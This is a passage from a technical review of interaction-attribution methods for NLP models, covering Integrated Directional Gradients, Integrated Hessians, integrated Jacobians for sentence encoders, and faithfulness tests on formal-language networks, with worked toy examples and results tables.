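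Sikdar and colleagues applied IDG to a version of BERT and two sizes of XLNet, a language model from 2019, each fine-tuned to classify sentiment on SST, Yelp and IMDB. The models' accuracy was between 0.915 and 0.983, except for BERT on SST, where it was 0.769. They searched the test data for negations and selected 100 examples by hand from each of Yelp and IMDB. The paper shows six trees but gives no quantitative results for IDG.

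They give several reasons for this. When an explanation looks wrong, one cannot tell whether the data, the model or the method is at fault, as Sundararajan and colleagues had argued. Deletion tests run the model on inputs outside its training distribution. Retraining produces a different model, so a change in the explanations might come from either the model or the method. They think human ratings have similar problems.

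These difficulties are real, and later work on deletion tests supports some of them. But none of them applies to a function whose interactions one can calculate, and a two-variable function would have been enough to show that IDG does not detect interactions. The printed examples are also weaker evidence than the tests that Sikdar and colleagues reject. They chose the sentences by looking for negation and judged the trees by whether the colours fit the meaning, which tests only plausibility, and on a selected sample. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), which also displays phrase scores on SST parse trees, at least had people rank its explanations against those of other methods.

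The trees mostly show changes of colour, which can occur without any interaction between words. A phrase's colour is the sign of its summed IG scores. Suppose a linear model scores "not" at −0.30, "really" at +0.05 and "funny" at +0.10. Then "really funny" sums to +0.15 and "not really funny" to −0.15, so the colour flips even though each word has the same effect in every sentence. Sikdar and colleagues take a flip in one SST review as evidence that the model and the method capture the interaction. The review's opening, which calls a film "literate and smart", is positive, and the phrases that follow turn the whole negative.

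Sikdar and colleagues use one of the six trees to explain a mistake by the model. The review begins "Though Ganesh is successful in a midlevel sort of way" and continues with a long complaint. Its true label is negative, but the model gave the positive class a probability of 0.56. They report that the model recognised the first part as positive and the second as negative. The first part has an importance of 0.176 and the second 0.824, so the part that opposes the prediction appears to be almost five times as important as the part that supports it.

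They suggest that the model's low confidence may account for the result and call for more investigation. Another possible explanation is the way IDG adds its scores. The second part is longer, and if some of its words support the positive class and others oppose it, their dividends add up instead of cancelling. An importance of 0.824 therefore does not mean that the second part had a large net effect on the output.

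### A quantitative test on hate speech

Ballestero Ribó tested IDG quantitatively on a BERT classifier that separates hateful posts from normal ones in HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators marked the words that made a post hateful. The classifier labeled 90.3% of 1,376 test posts correctly, and he evaluated explanations only for those posts. Higher scores are better on all three measures below. SHAP estimates Shapley values.

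| Measure, for single words | IDG | IG | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the annotators (area under the precision-recall curve) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Comprehensiveness, as an area over all thresholds | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Sufficiency, as one minus the area over all thresholds | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Of the three, IDG was the most plausible and the least faithful. Its way of adding up pieces may have helped it agree with the annotators, because many slurs are rare words that a tokenizer splits into several tokens.

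The two measures of faithfulness favor methods that concentrate their scores on a few words. Ballestero Ribó scaled each method's scores so that their absolute values add up to 1, removed or kept all words above a threshold, and averaged the results over thresholds from 0 to 1. Suppose removing one slur lowers the probability by 0.9 and removing any other word has no effect. A method that gives the slur a score of 0.5 gets a comprehensiveness of 0.45, and one that gives it 0.2 gets 0.18, although both may rank it first. IDG tends to spread its scores evenly across words, so some of its deficit may come from the measures.

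The same problem affects the comparison between words and phrases. For phrases, Ballestero Ribó reports 0.13 for comprehensiveness and 0.72 for sufficiency, both better than IDG's word scores, and concludes that the method captures dependencies that word scores miss. But a sentence has fewer phrases than words, so each phrase gets a larger share. At the top of the tree, a single group has a score of 1, and the comprehensiveness test removes the entire text at every threshold. He gives less weight to levels with long phrases, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. He tested no other method on phrases, so the figures do not show that IDG scores them well.

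*PE* (2024) presents a later method for building hierarchies of phrases and compares it with six rival methods, but not with IDG. Heese (2021) extended IDG to images in *Applying an Axiomatic Model Attribution Technique to Deep-Learning Image Modeling*, using the segments of a picture as the groups.

### The parse tree as a summary of IG

The useful part of IDG is the parse tree. Twenty or thirty coloured words are hard to interpret, and the score for "not" means little until the reader knows what the word negates. Aghababaei and colleagues addressed this by adding the IG scores of words that belong together, as in "not lazy". A parse tree groups words systematically at every level, from single words to the whole text, so readers can choose how much detail to see.

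For that purpose, the plain sum of the IG scores in each phrase is a better number than IDG's importance:

Score of phrase S = Σ IGᵢ, for all features i in S

It has the same sign as IDG(S), so the colours stay the same, and it requires no further gradients. A word with no effect adds nothing to any phrase's score. The phrase scores at each level add up to the change in the output, as long as the phrases cover the text without overlapping. In the Ganesh review, words with opposite effects would cancel, and the sums for the two halves would show which half moved the output further from the baseline, and in which direction.

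These sums have all of IG's weaknesses, including its dependence on the baseline and its blended inputs. They also score a phrase only as the sum of its words' scores, so x1 + x2 and 2·x1·x2 still get identical scores. The second-order gradients in *Explaining Explanations* (2020) can distinguish the two functions, but they score only pairs of words.

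## Integrated Hessians: scores for pairs of words

Integrated Hessians gives every pair of words a score. Unlike Integrated Directional Gradients, it distinguishes the sum function from the product function. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced it in *Explaining Explanations* in 2020 and published a longer version in 2021. IG divides the change in the output among the words. Integrated Hessians then divides each word's IG score into a part due to the word itself and a part due to each other word.

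Integrated Hessians does well on simulated data with known interactions, but it reports part of an interaction as main effects. The original evidence that it explains language models consists of selected examples.

### Applying IG to its own scores

The second derivative ∂²F/∂x1∂x2 measures how fast the gradient with respect to x1 changes as x2 changes. If it is zero everywhere, x1 has the same effect whatever the value of x2, so the two do not interact. For example, it is 0 for F = x1 + x2 and 2 for F = 2·x1·x2. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives for all pairs of variables.

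A second derivative at the input alone has the same weakness as a gradient there, because both are zero where the output is flat. Janizek and colleagues therefore needed a path, and they got one by noticing that an IG score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply IG to it. With φᵢ(x) for the IG score of variable i, the score of a pair is:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = φⱼ(φᵢ(x))

For the product function with a zero baseline, the IG score of x1 at any input is x1·x2. IG splits this score equally between x1 and x2, so at the input (1,1) each contributes 0.5 to the score of x1. For the sum function, the IG score of x1 is just x1, so x2 contributes nothing to it.

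Written out for two different variables, the definition becomes:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The inner use of IG integrates over α, and the outer one integrates over β. The factor α appears because when xⱼ changes, a point that is a fraction α of the way along the inner path moves only α times as much. The factor β appears because the outer path evaluates the IG score at inputs where xᵢ has covered only a fraction β of its distance from the baseline. When i = j, the formula has an extra term that contains the ordinary gradient.

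Two equations follow from the completeness of IG:

Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Γᵢᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x) − Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x), where the sum is over all j other than i

Janizek and colleagues call the first equation interaction completeness. In the second, they define the main effect of variable i as its IG score minus the sum of its scores with all other variables. Integrated Hessians also inherits linearity and implementation invariance from IG, and Γᵢⱼ always equals Γⱼᵢ.

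The double integral reduces to a single integral along IG's straight line, because α and β appear only as a product. With t = αβ, the point t has weight −t × ln t, which is zero at the baseline and at the real input and peaks at t ≈ 0.37. About 60% of the total weight falls on the half of the line nearer the baseline. IG weights all points equally, so for text, Integrated Hessians relies on blended embeddings even more than IG does.

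### From embedding numbers to words

In a language model, i and j are single numbers in the embeddings. The score for two words s and t is the sum over all pairs of their numbers:

Γ(s, t) = Σₐ Σ_b Γₛₐ,ₜ_b, where a runs over the numbers of s and b over those of t

A word's main effect is the same sum, taken over pairs of numbers within its own embedding. The main effect and the word's scores with the other words still add up to its IG score.

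A 25-token sentence in DistilBERT has 19,200 embedding numbers, so its Hessian has about 369 million entries. At each interpolation point, a program can multiply the gradients for one word by that word's distances from the baseline, add up the products, and differentiate the total with respect to all the embeddings at once, rather than compute the entries one at a time. This takes one extra gradient computation per word, or 25 per interpolation point.

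### What the scores are for the toy functions

The table compares Integrated Hessians with values computed from the four outputs F(0,0), F(1,0), F(0,1) and F(1,1). The pair's score is Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁. The last function is a version of XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one variable is on and 0 otherwise.

| Function | Main effects, Integrated Hessians | Main effects, four outputs | Pair, Integrated Hessians | Pair, four outputs |
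| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + x2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2·x1·x2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 0.67, 0.67 | 1, 1 | −0.35 | −1 |
| x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | −1 | −2 |

The pair's score has the right sign in every row and is zero when the variables work independently, which is a clear advance on IG and Integrated Directional Gradients. But the scores are too small. In the product function, neither variable has any effect by itself, yet Integrated Hessians assigns half of the output to main effects.

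Janizek and colleagues use XOR to show why pair scores are needed. They trained a small network on it and explained two inputs with a zero baseline. IG gave both variables a score of 0 at (0,0), where nothing differs from the baseline, and also at (1,1), where the two effects cancel. Integrated Hessians also gave zeros at (0,0), but at (1,1) it gave each variable a main effect of 5.48 and the pair an interaction score of −5.48 in each of its two matrix cells. The second derivatives at the input itself would not have shown this interaction, because the trained network's output is flat around all four data points.

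### Where the rest of the interaction goes

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain the missing half with synergy functions. A synergy function of a group of variables depends on all of them and is zero whenever any one is at its baseline. Every model can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus a sum of synergy functions, one for each group. An interaction method can then be described by how it distributes each synergy function among its scores.

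For a product of powers, x1ᵃ·x2ᵇ, with a zero baseline, Integrated Hessians distributes the output in these shares:

- main effect of x1: a²/(a + b)²
- main effect of x2: b²/(a + b)²
- the pair: 2ab/(a + b)²

With both exponents equal to 1, Integrated Hessians assigns a quarter of the output to each variable's main effect and half to their interaction. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2, it assigns 98% to the main effect of x1 and less than 2% to the interaction, although the function is zero whenever x2 is zero.

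Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say this fails what they call the baseline test for interactions, which requires a method that scores single variables and pairs to credit a synergy function of two variables to that pair alone. Their augmented Integrated Hessians passes the test. It measures each main effect and each pair's interaction directly from the model's outputs, subtracts these parts from the model, and applies Integrated Hessians only to the remainder, which involves three or more variables. For the product function, it gives the pair the full 2 units.

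No method that scores only single variables and pairs can represent a three-way synergy exactly, so how to divide the synergy among them is a matter of convention. For x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1), both versions of Integrated Hessians give each variable 1/9 and each pair 2/9. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose Sum of Powers, which gives each pair 1/3 and the single variables nothing. They recommend it to people looking specifically for strong interactions between pairs, but doubt that one method is best for every purpose.

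A drawback of augmentation for text is that it requires the model's output for inputs that keep only one or two words and replace the rest with the baseline. A 25-word sentence has 325 such inputs, and few classifiers have learned to handle a sentence that is almost entirely padding.

The original scores can also be defended. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ₁₂ in two ways, as the effect of combining two variables and as the part of x1's IG score that is due to x2. Under the second interpretation, 0.5 is correct for the product function, because x1's IG score is x1·x2 and depends equally on both variables. But then Γ₁₁ is not a main effect in the usual sense, and a large value does not show that a word matters by itself.

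### Networks without second derivatives

Many networks use ReLU, which makes them piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they are undefined. A program that applies the formula to a ReLU network will therefore give every pair of words an interaction score of zero.

The capped function min(1, x1 + x2), which equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), shows what goes wrong. It bends only where x1 + x2 = 1. Applying IG twice gives −0.17 for each of the pair's two cells, but the formula with second derivatives gives 0 for each. With that formula, the four cells add up to 1.69 instead of 1, so checking completeness would reveal the problem.

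Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve that follows it closely:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

This β controls how sharp the bend is and is unrelated to the β in the integral. (The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make the curve fall where ReLU rises.) At β = 10, SoftPlus is 0.069 at x = 0, where ReLU is 0, and the two are practically equal at x = 1. For the capped function, SoftPlus recovers a score of −0.169 per cell. The network needs no retraining, and Janizek and colleagues cite an earlier proof that replacing ReLU with SoftPlus barely changes a model's outputs and first-order attributions.

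A smaller β makes the bend gentler and the integral easier to approximate. For a network with one layer and d input features, Janizek and colleagues bound the number of interpolation points k needed to keep the error below ε:

k ≤ O(dβ²/ε)

So doubling β can quadruple the number of points, and halving the permitted error can double it. The printed proof does not quite establish this, because its error estimate contains the factor (2k − 1)/k, which approaches 2 as k grows, so the estimate never becomes small. For a grid of k × k points the factor should be (2k − 1)/k², so k is probably the number of points in each direction of the double integral.

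In random networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, the error also fell faster when β was smaller. Janizek and colleagues report that about 50 points are enough for most problems and that fewer than 300 were enough for all of theirs. However, a smaller β makes the smoothed network differ more from the one the user wanted to explain. DistilBERT avoids this trade-off because its activation function, GELU, is already smooth.

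### Tests on simulated interactions

To test the method, Janizek and colleagues adapted remove-and-retrain, the test that Madsen and colleagues also adapted for text. An interaction is harder to remove than a word, because deleting a pair of variables also removes their main effects. A test that deleted pairs would therefore reward a method for finding main effects. For example, in x1 + x2 + 0.1·x3·x4, with every variable equal to 1, only x3 and x4 interact, but deleting them lowers the output by only 0.1, while deleting x1 and x2 lowers it by 2.

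They avoided this by using artificial data and interfering with the labels instead of the inputs:

1. Draw 10 independent features from a normal distribution, and make the label a weighted sum of 20 interactions between pairs.
2. Train a network on the data and rank the interactions with each method.
3. Multiply the highest-ranked interactions in the labels by random noise, retrain the network, and measure its error.

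The error rises faster when a method is better at finding the largest interactions. Janizek and colleagues ran the test with five kinds of interaction, including products, maxima and tanh(x1 + x2). Integrated Hessians outperformed all four heuristic methods on every kind and tied with two methods based on Shapley values.

This is good evidence that Integrated Hessians can rank interactions, but the test would not detect the misallocation that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe, because the ranking stays the same if a method reports half of every product. The data also contain no interactions among three or more features, which are probably common in text.

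The 2020 version compares the methods more directly. It uses five features and measures the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true contributions for individual inputs.

| Method | Products of two features | Minimum or maximum of two features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Second derivative at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 |
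| Contextual Decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The low scores in the last column may be partly due to the test itself. It appears to count the whole term, such as max(x1, x2), as the true interaction, but such terms also contain main effects, so a perfect method would not reach a correlation of 1. For instance, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the maximum is 1, all of it due to x1, and the interaction computed from four outputs is 0.

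Janizek and colleagues also timed the methods on 1,000 inputs with 5, 50 and 500 features. Integrated Hessians was slower than the heuristic methods with few features, but became faster than several of them as the number grew, because those methods run the model separately for each pair. The Shapley Interaction Index, even when estimated from only 200 samples, would have taken about 1,000 hours with 500 features.

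That advantage does not apply to short texts. Methods that delete or replace whole words can ignore the individual numbers in the embeddings. For a 25-word sentence, measuring all 300 pairwise interactions by deletion takes 326 runs of the model: one on the full text, 25 with a single word removed, and 300 with a pair removed. Integrated Hessians with 256 interpolation points needs 6,400 second-order gradient computations, even with the shortcut of handling one word at a time.

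### A dispute over what to measure

One of the heuristic methods in the simulations came from a rival framework called Archipelago, which detects which features interact, merges them into groups, then scores each group by the change in output when only that group is present. *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* introduced Archipelago in 2020. The paper, whose comparisons included Integrated Hessians, reports that Archipelago's explanations are significantly more interpretable than those of comparable methods, judged against standard annotation labels.

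Janizek and colleagues object that this last number is the group's total contribution, not its interaction. For x1 + x2 + 0.1·x1·x2 at (1,1), Archipelago's score for the group would be 2.1, although the interaction is only 0.1. They therefore compared Integrated Hessians only with Archipelago's detection step, which computes the four-output difference once with the other features present and once with them at the baseline, then squares the results. Squaring removes the sign, so the score doesn't show whether words reinforce each other or are redundant.

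The objection seems right to the extent that the two methods measure different things. A reader needs the total to see how much "not bad" contributed to a review, and the interaction to see whether "not" changes the effect of "bad". In either case, agreement with annotations measures only plausibility.

### The examples from DistilBERT

For text, Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where it reached 0.907 accuracy. They explained its predictions using 256 interpolation points and a baseline they describe as the embedding of the padding token. IG performed poorly with this baseline in Enguehard's experiments on the same type of model.

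Janizek and colleagues' first example is "this movie was not bad", which DistilBERT classified as positive with 98.2% confidence. The words "not" and "bad" have a positive interaction, although "bad" by itself counts against the prediction. A simpler convolutional network, with an accuracy of 0.82, classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence and showed mostly negative interactions, such as those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". Janizek and colleagues conclude that the interactions explain why DistilBERT does better. But the colour scale runs to ±0.4 for DistilBERT and only ±0.0015 for the convolutional network. If both charts use the same units, the convolutional network has almost no interactions, and the colours make them look far more important than they are.

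In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", "painfully" has a negative attribution but a large positive interaction with "funny". IG's word scores would not show this interaction.

The most informative example is a series of phrases that runs from "a bad movie" and "a bad, terrible movie" up to a phrase with four negative adjectives. Each adjective interacts negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interact more positively with each other as their number grows. The model's confidence that the phrase is negative hardly changes, from 0.9981 with one adjective to 0.9984 with four. Janizek and colleagues attribute the positive scores to saturation. One adjective is almost enough for the prediction, so adding others divides roughly the same total among them, and each makes the others less important. The capped function has the same structure, with the signs reversed because these words lower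 the score. This series is better evidence than a single sentence because Janizek and colleagues varied the text systematically and the scores changed as expected under saturation, though it covers only one pattern.

Individual examples can suggest hypotheses about a model and show that the method sometimes produces sensible scores, but not how often it does so or whether the scores are faithful. Janizek and colleagues also print several less intuitive results, such as a negative interaction within "a good" and a positive one within "this english". They acknowledge that many interactions make little sense to people and suggest that this may be because the training data is too limited or because the model has learned interactions among more than two words.

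Either could be true. But if we treat intuitive scores as evidence for the method and odd ones as evidence against the model or its data, no example can count against the method. A fair test needs a model whose interactions are known in advance. Integrated Hessians later failed such a test on formal languages.

Integrated Hessians can report part of an interaction as a main effect, which also makes these examples harder to interpret. In a review that praises a director for getting realistic performances from a "nonprofessional" cast, "nonprofessional" has a negative main effect, which the rest of the sentence outweighs. Part of that effect may come from interactions with other words, so one would have to run the model on the word without its context to check whether the model treats the word itself as negative.

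### Token pairs in sentence encoders

The split disappears in one kind of model. A sentence encoder turns a text into a single vector, and search engines and similar tools compare two texts by comparing their vectors. Its output depends on two texts at once, so the natural question is which words in one text match which words in the other. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, answer it with a method they call integrated Jacobians. (A Siamese encoder applies the same network to both texts.)

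The similarity score of texts a and b is the dot product of their vectors, f(a, b) = e(a) · e(b). With r as the baseline for both texts, the method starts from the same combination of four outputs that defines an interaction between two variables:

f(a, b) − f(a, r) − f(r, b) + f(r, r) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ × (bⱼ − rⱼ)

The matrix Jₐ contains the gradient of each number in the output vector, averaged along the straight line from r to a, and J_b does the same for b. Adding up the terms for all the numbers in two tokens' embeddings gives one score for that pair.

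This method moves each text along its own path, whereas Integrated Hessians moves all the variables together. If x1 comes from one text and x2 from the other, the pair receives all 2 units of the product function and the main effects are zero. The method needs only first-order gradients, because the second derivative of a dot product across its two inputs is a product of first derivatives. It therefore works with ReLU. Like IG, it does not show interactions within a single text.

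To make the pair scores add up to the similarity, Möller and colleagues had to change the model so that the baseline has zero similarity to every text. They subtracted the vector of a padding sequence from every text's vector, replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, and fine-tuned the model again. Correlation with human similarity ratings fell only slightly for their best encoder, S-MPNet, from 87.6 to 85.9 (out of 100), but a model built directly on RoBERTa dropped from 86.1 to 77.7.

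The number of interpolation points is a bigger obstacle. For S-MPNet, 50 points gave an error of about 0.005 for the activations in layer 9, but layer 7 needed 1,000 points for similar accuracy. For layers closer to the input, the error had not begun to converge at 2,500 points, the most that Möller and colleagues could run. RoBERTa did better, with an error of about 0.01 at the input. So the published findings for S-MPNet concern pairs of internal vectors, which already contain information from surrounding words.

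In one example, the method matches "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the similarity score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Bringing the standard deviation below 5 points requires including at least 78% of the token pairs, so a short list of the strongest matches can badly misrepresent a particular score. The strongest pairs mostly involved nouns and verbs. In layer 11, about 38% of all pair scores were negative, which means that mismatches as well as matches contribute to the similarity score.

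Möller and colleagues call the attributions provably correct because they add up to the prediction. As with IG, this sum confirms the total but not how the method divides it. The researchers suggest that DIG's path might improve the method.

Later versions do not require retraining the encoder. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), an approximate form works on unmodified models and correlates sufficiently with the exact one. On unmodified models, the pair scores add up to the combination of four outputs, not to the similarity score. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends the method to models with a different encoder for each input, such as CLIP, which compares captions with images. The extended method scores each pair of a caption token and an image patch. *Off-the-Shelf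 Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses such scores to predict where people look in a picture as they hear a sentence.

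## Testing interaction methods on models that have learned a known grammar

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) tested Integrated Hessians and other interaction methods on small networks trained to recognise artificial languages, in which a few rules decide whether a string is well-formed. The rules specify which symbols depend on each other, so a good interaction method should find those pairs in the trained network. This is the most direct faithfulness test of interaction methods for text, and Integrated Hessians does poorly on most of it.

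### From a grammar to a score

The test has four steps:

1. Generate well-formed strings from a grammar.
2. Make a corrupted copy of each string by changing one symbol.
3. Train a network to tell the two kinds apart until it makes no mistakes on the training or test data.
4. Score every pair of symbols with an interaction method, and check how high it ranks the pairs that the grammar links.

Jumelet and Zuidema reason that a network relying on a rough rule of thumb would make some mistakes, so a network that makes none must use the grammar. They call such a network a "grey box" because they know what information it uses but not how. Their main results are for a single-layer LSTM with 20 hidden units, and they report similar results for transformers.

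Their measure is the average relative rank (ARR):

ARR = (1/|I|) × Σ R(i, j)/(N − 1), summed over all linked pairs (i, j) in I

N is the number of symbols in the string. R(i, j) is the rank of symbol j among all the scores in symbol i's row, from 0 for the lowest to N − 1 for the highest. Suppose a method gives these scores to the string "([])", where the outer brackets belong together and so do the inner ones:

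| | ( | [ | ] | ) | Rank of the partner | Relative rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ( | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3 | 1 |
| [ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| ] | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| ) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The ARR is the average of the last column, 0.92. Random scores give about 0.5.

### The rival methods

Jumelet and Zuidema compared Integrated Hessians with these methods:

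- **Group ablation** removes both symbols and measures the drop in the output. It extends occlusion from one word to two.
- **Archipelago** merges interacting symbols into sets and scores each set by the rise in output when only that set is present.
- **The Shapley interaction index (SII)** computes the four-output difference for every possible selection of the remaining symbols and averages the results.
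- **The Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII)** averages the same differences but gives more weight to selections with few other symbols. Its pair scores and main effects add up to the total change in output.
- **The plain Hessian** is the squared second derivative at the input itself. It needs no baseline. A variant, Hessian times input, also multiplies by the embeddings.

The toy functions show that some of these methods do not measure interactions in the sense used so far. The input is again (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0).

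| Method | x1 + x2 | 2·x1·x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group ablation | 2 | 2 |
| Archipelago | 2 | 2 |
| SII and STII | 0 | 2 |
| Plain Hessian | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0 | 1 |

Group ablation and Archipelago include the main effects, so they cannot distinguish the two functions. ARR depends only on which pairs rank highest, so it doesn't penalise them for this. It also doesn't penalise Integrated Hessians for reporting half of a product as main effects.

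### What to put in place of a missing symbol

Every method except the two Hessian ones needs a baseline, and Jumelet and Zuidema tried four kinds.

A static baseline is one fixed replacement, such as the zero vector. For brackets, they also tried swapping each bracket for the other type, so "(" becomes "[" and ")" becomes "]". An expected baseline averages the scores computed against many complete strings, as Expected Gradients does for IG. These strings can be well-formed or corrupted.

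The other two kinds of baseline fill only the gaps and average the model's output over many fillings. An interventional baseline draws replacements without regard to the remaining symbols, whereas an observational baseline draws replacements that fit them. Integrated Hessians requires a complete string at the start of its path, so Jumelet and Zuidema tested it only with static and expected baselines.

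### Results on the formal languages

In the simplest language, the identity rule, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are the same. There are three symbols, and whatever comes after the second position is irrelevant. The plain Hessian had an ARR of 0.93 and Hessian times input 0.66. The scores of the other methods depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Integrated Hessians | Group ablation | Archipelago | SII | STII |
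| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Well-formed samples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted samples | 0.31 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The performance of Integrated Hessians on the same network ranges from perfect to worse than chance, depending only on the baseline. With a zero baseline, it also does worse than the plain Hessian, whose weakness in flat regions it was supposed to correct.

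Corrupted samples give a weaker signal than well-formed ones, which explains part of the gap between the two kinds of samples. Suppose the string begins with "aa", and the model outputs 1 when the first two symbols match and 0 when they don't. The interaction computed from four outputs averages 4/3 over the three possible well-formed openings, but only 1/3 over the six corrupted ones. Four of those six share a symbol with "aa", and a symbol that doesn't change cannot interact with anything. This is not the whole explanation, since both Shapley indices found the pair anyway and 0.31 is well below chance.

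The second language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema generated 15,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, nested at most four deep.

| Baseline | Integrated Hessians | Group ablation | Archipelago | SII | STII |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.591 | 0.684 | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.583 |
| Bracket swap | 0.837 | 1.000 | 0.528 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
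| Well-formed samples | 0.723 | 0.916 | 0.250 | 0.921 | 0.876 |
| Corrupted samples | 0.665 | 0.884 | 0.554 | 0.895 | 0.820 |
| Observational | – | 0.956 | – | 0.989 | 0.991 |

The plain Hessian scored 0.413. Integrated Hessians scored 0.837 at its best, which would place a bracket's true partner about three places below the top of the ranking in a string of 20 symbols. Archipelago's low scores may come from its merging step, which gives all the pairs in a set the same score.

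The bracket swap works so well because of how brackets nest. If one swaps both brackets of a matching pair, "([])" becomes "(())", which is still well-formed. Swapping any other two brackets, or just one, always breaks the string. Every bracket therefore has the same effect by itself, and any difference between pairs must come from the interaction. This helps to explain how group ablation could score 1.000 without separating interactions from main effects. (By the printed formula, matching pairs would have the smallest drop and rank last, so the evaluation presumably ranked the scores in the opposite order.)

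Choosing replacements that keep a string well-formed requires knowing much of the grammar, so the swap can't be used on a model whose grammar is unknown. Samples of well-formed text are a more realistic baseline. Integrated Hessians did better with them than with the zero baseline in all three languages that Jumelet and Zuidema tried. In the third, where the second half of each string mirrors the first, its ARR rose from 0.505 to 0.693, but group ablation and SII both scored 1.000 with the same samples.

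Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each had a perfect score on the identity rule with one baseline, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that these methods "consistently fail" to find the correct interactions is too strong for that rule. On the other two languages, Integrated Hessians was clearly worse than group ablation and the Shapley indices with every baseline except zero.

### Whether perfect accuracy proves that the model uses the grammar

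In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample to the general principle. They trained an image classifier on artificial pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

Under the identity rule, no single symbol predicts the label, so a network that labels every combination correctly must compare the first two symbols.

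A network could get every training and test example in the bracket task right just by counting brackets, without tracking which bracket closes which. A well-formed string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]", and changing any one bracket makes these counts unequal. The string "([)]" would test whether a network only counts, because its counts are equal but its nesting is wrong, but changing one bracket in a well-formed string can never produce it.

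The bracket-swap results suggest that the LSTM did more than count. In "()()", swapping the first and last brackets for square ones gives "[)(]", which still has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets of each type. A counting network would respond to this as it does to swapping a matching pair, so group ablation could not reliably pick out the true partner. Group ablation did reliably pick it out, with an ARR of 1.000. This evidence from the network's responses to altered strings is more informative than the accuracy figure.

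Two networks that handle every string correctly can still differ at the blended embeddings between strings. Integrated Hessians takes second derivatives at these embeddings, where accuracy on strings doesn't constrain the model's behaviour. If the LSTM behaves strangely there, Integrated Hessians may describe that behaviour correctly and still get a low ARR. SII with sampled replacements avoids this problem because it runs the model only on real symbols.

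*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) shows how much this can affect IG. Hao set the weights of several LSTMs by hand, so there was no doubt about how they worked. Two of them detected whether a string contains certain letters in a certain order, possibly with others in between. One kept counts and the other moved between a fixed set of states, but they classified every string identically.

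Hao then removed the symbol with the highest score, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until the string no longer contained any of the target sequences. With IG scores, this meant removing an average of 47.5% of the symbols on the counting network, close to the best possible 42.7%. On the other network it meant removing 94.9%, hardly better than the 96.1% for random removal. For a third network, which predicts the next closing bracket, IG gave every symbol a score of zero in all the printed examples. That network's output changes in very steep steps, which the interpolation points probably missed.

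We know how a hand-built network works, but a trained network may not work like any of them. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets and found very different attention patterns among models with at least 97% accuracy. Most did not show the pattern that earlier researchers had expected, with attention on the last unclosed bracket.

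### Acceptability judgments with RoBERTa

Jumelet and Zuidema next tried the methods on English. They used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. They had no known grammar to compare against, so they used a dependency parse, in which each word except the root is attached to a parent. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for instance, "sugar" is attached to "mixed". ARR measures how highly each word's parent ranks by strength of interaction with that word.

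They kept only sentences of at most 14 tokens in which no word was split into pieces, which left about 60% of the validation set. The length limit made exact Shapley indices feasible to compute, since 14 tokens already have 16,384 subsets. The last two rows are interventional baselines that use word counts from a sample of Google Books.

| Baseline | Integrated Hessians | Group ablation | SII | STII |
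| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.577 | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.741 |
| Padding | 0.516 | 0.757 | 0.668 | 0.708 |
| Words drawn separately | – | 0.518 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
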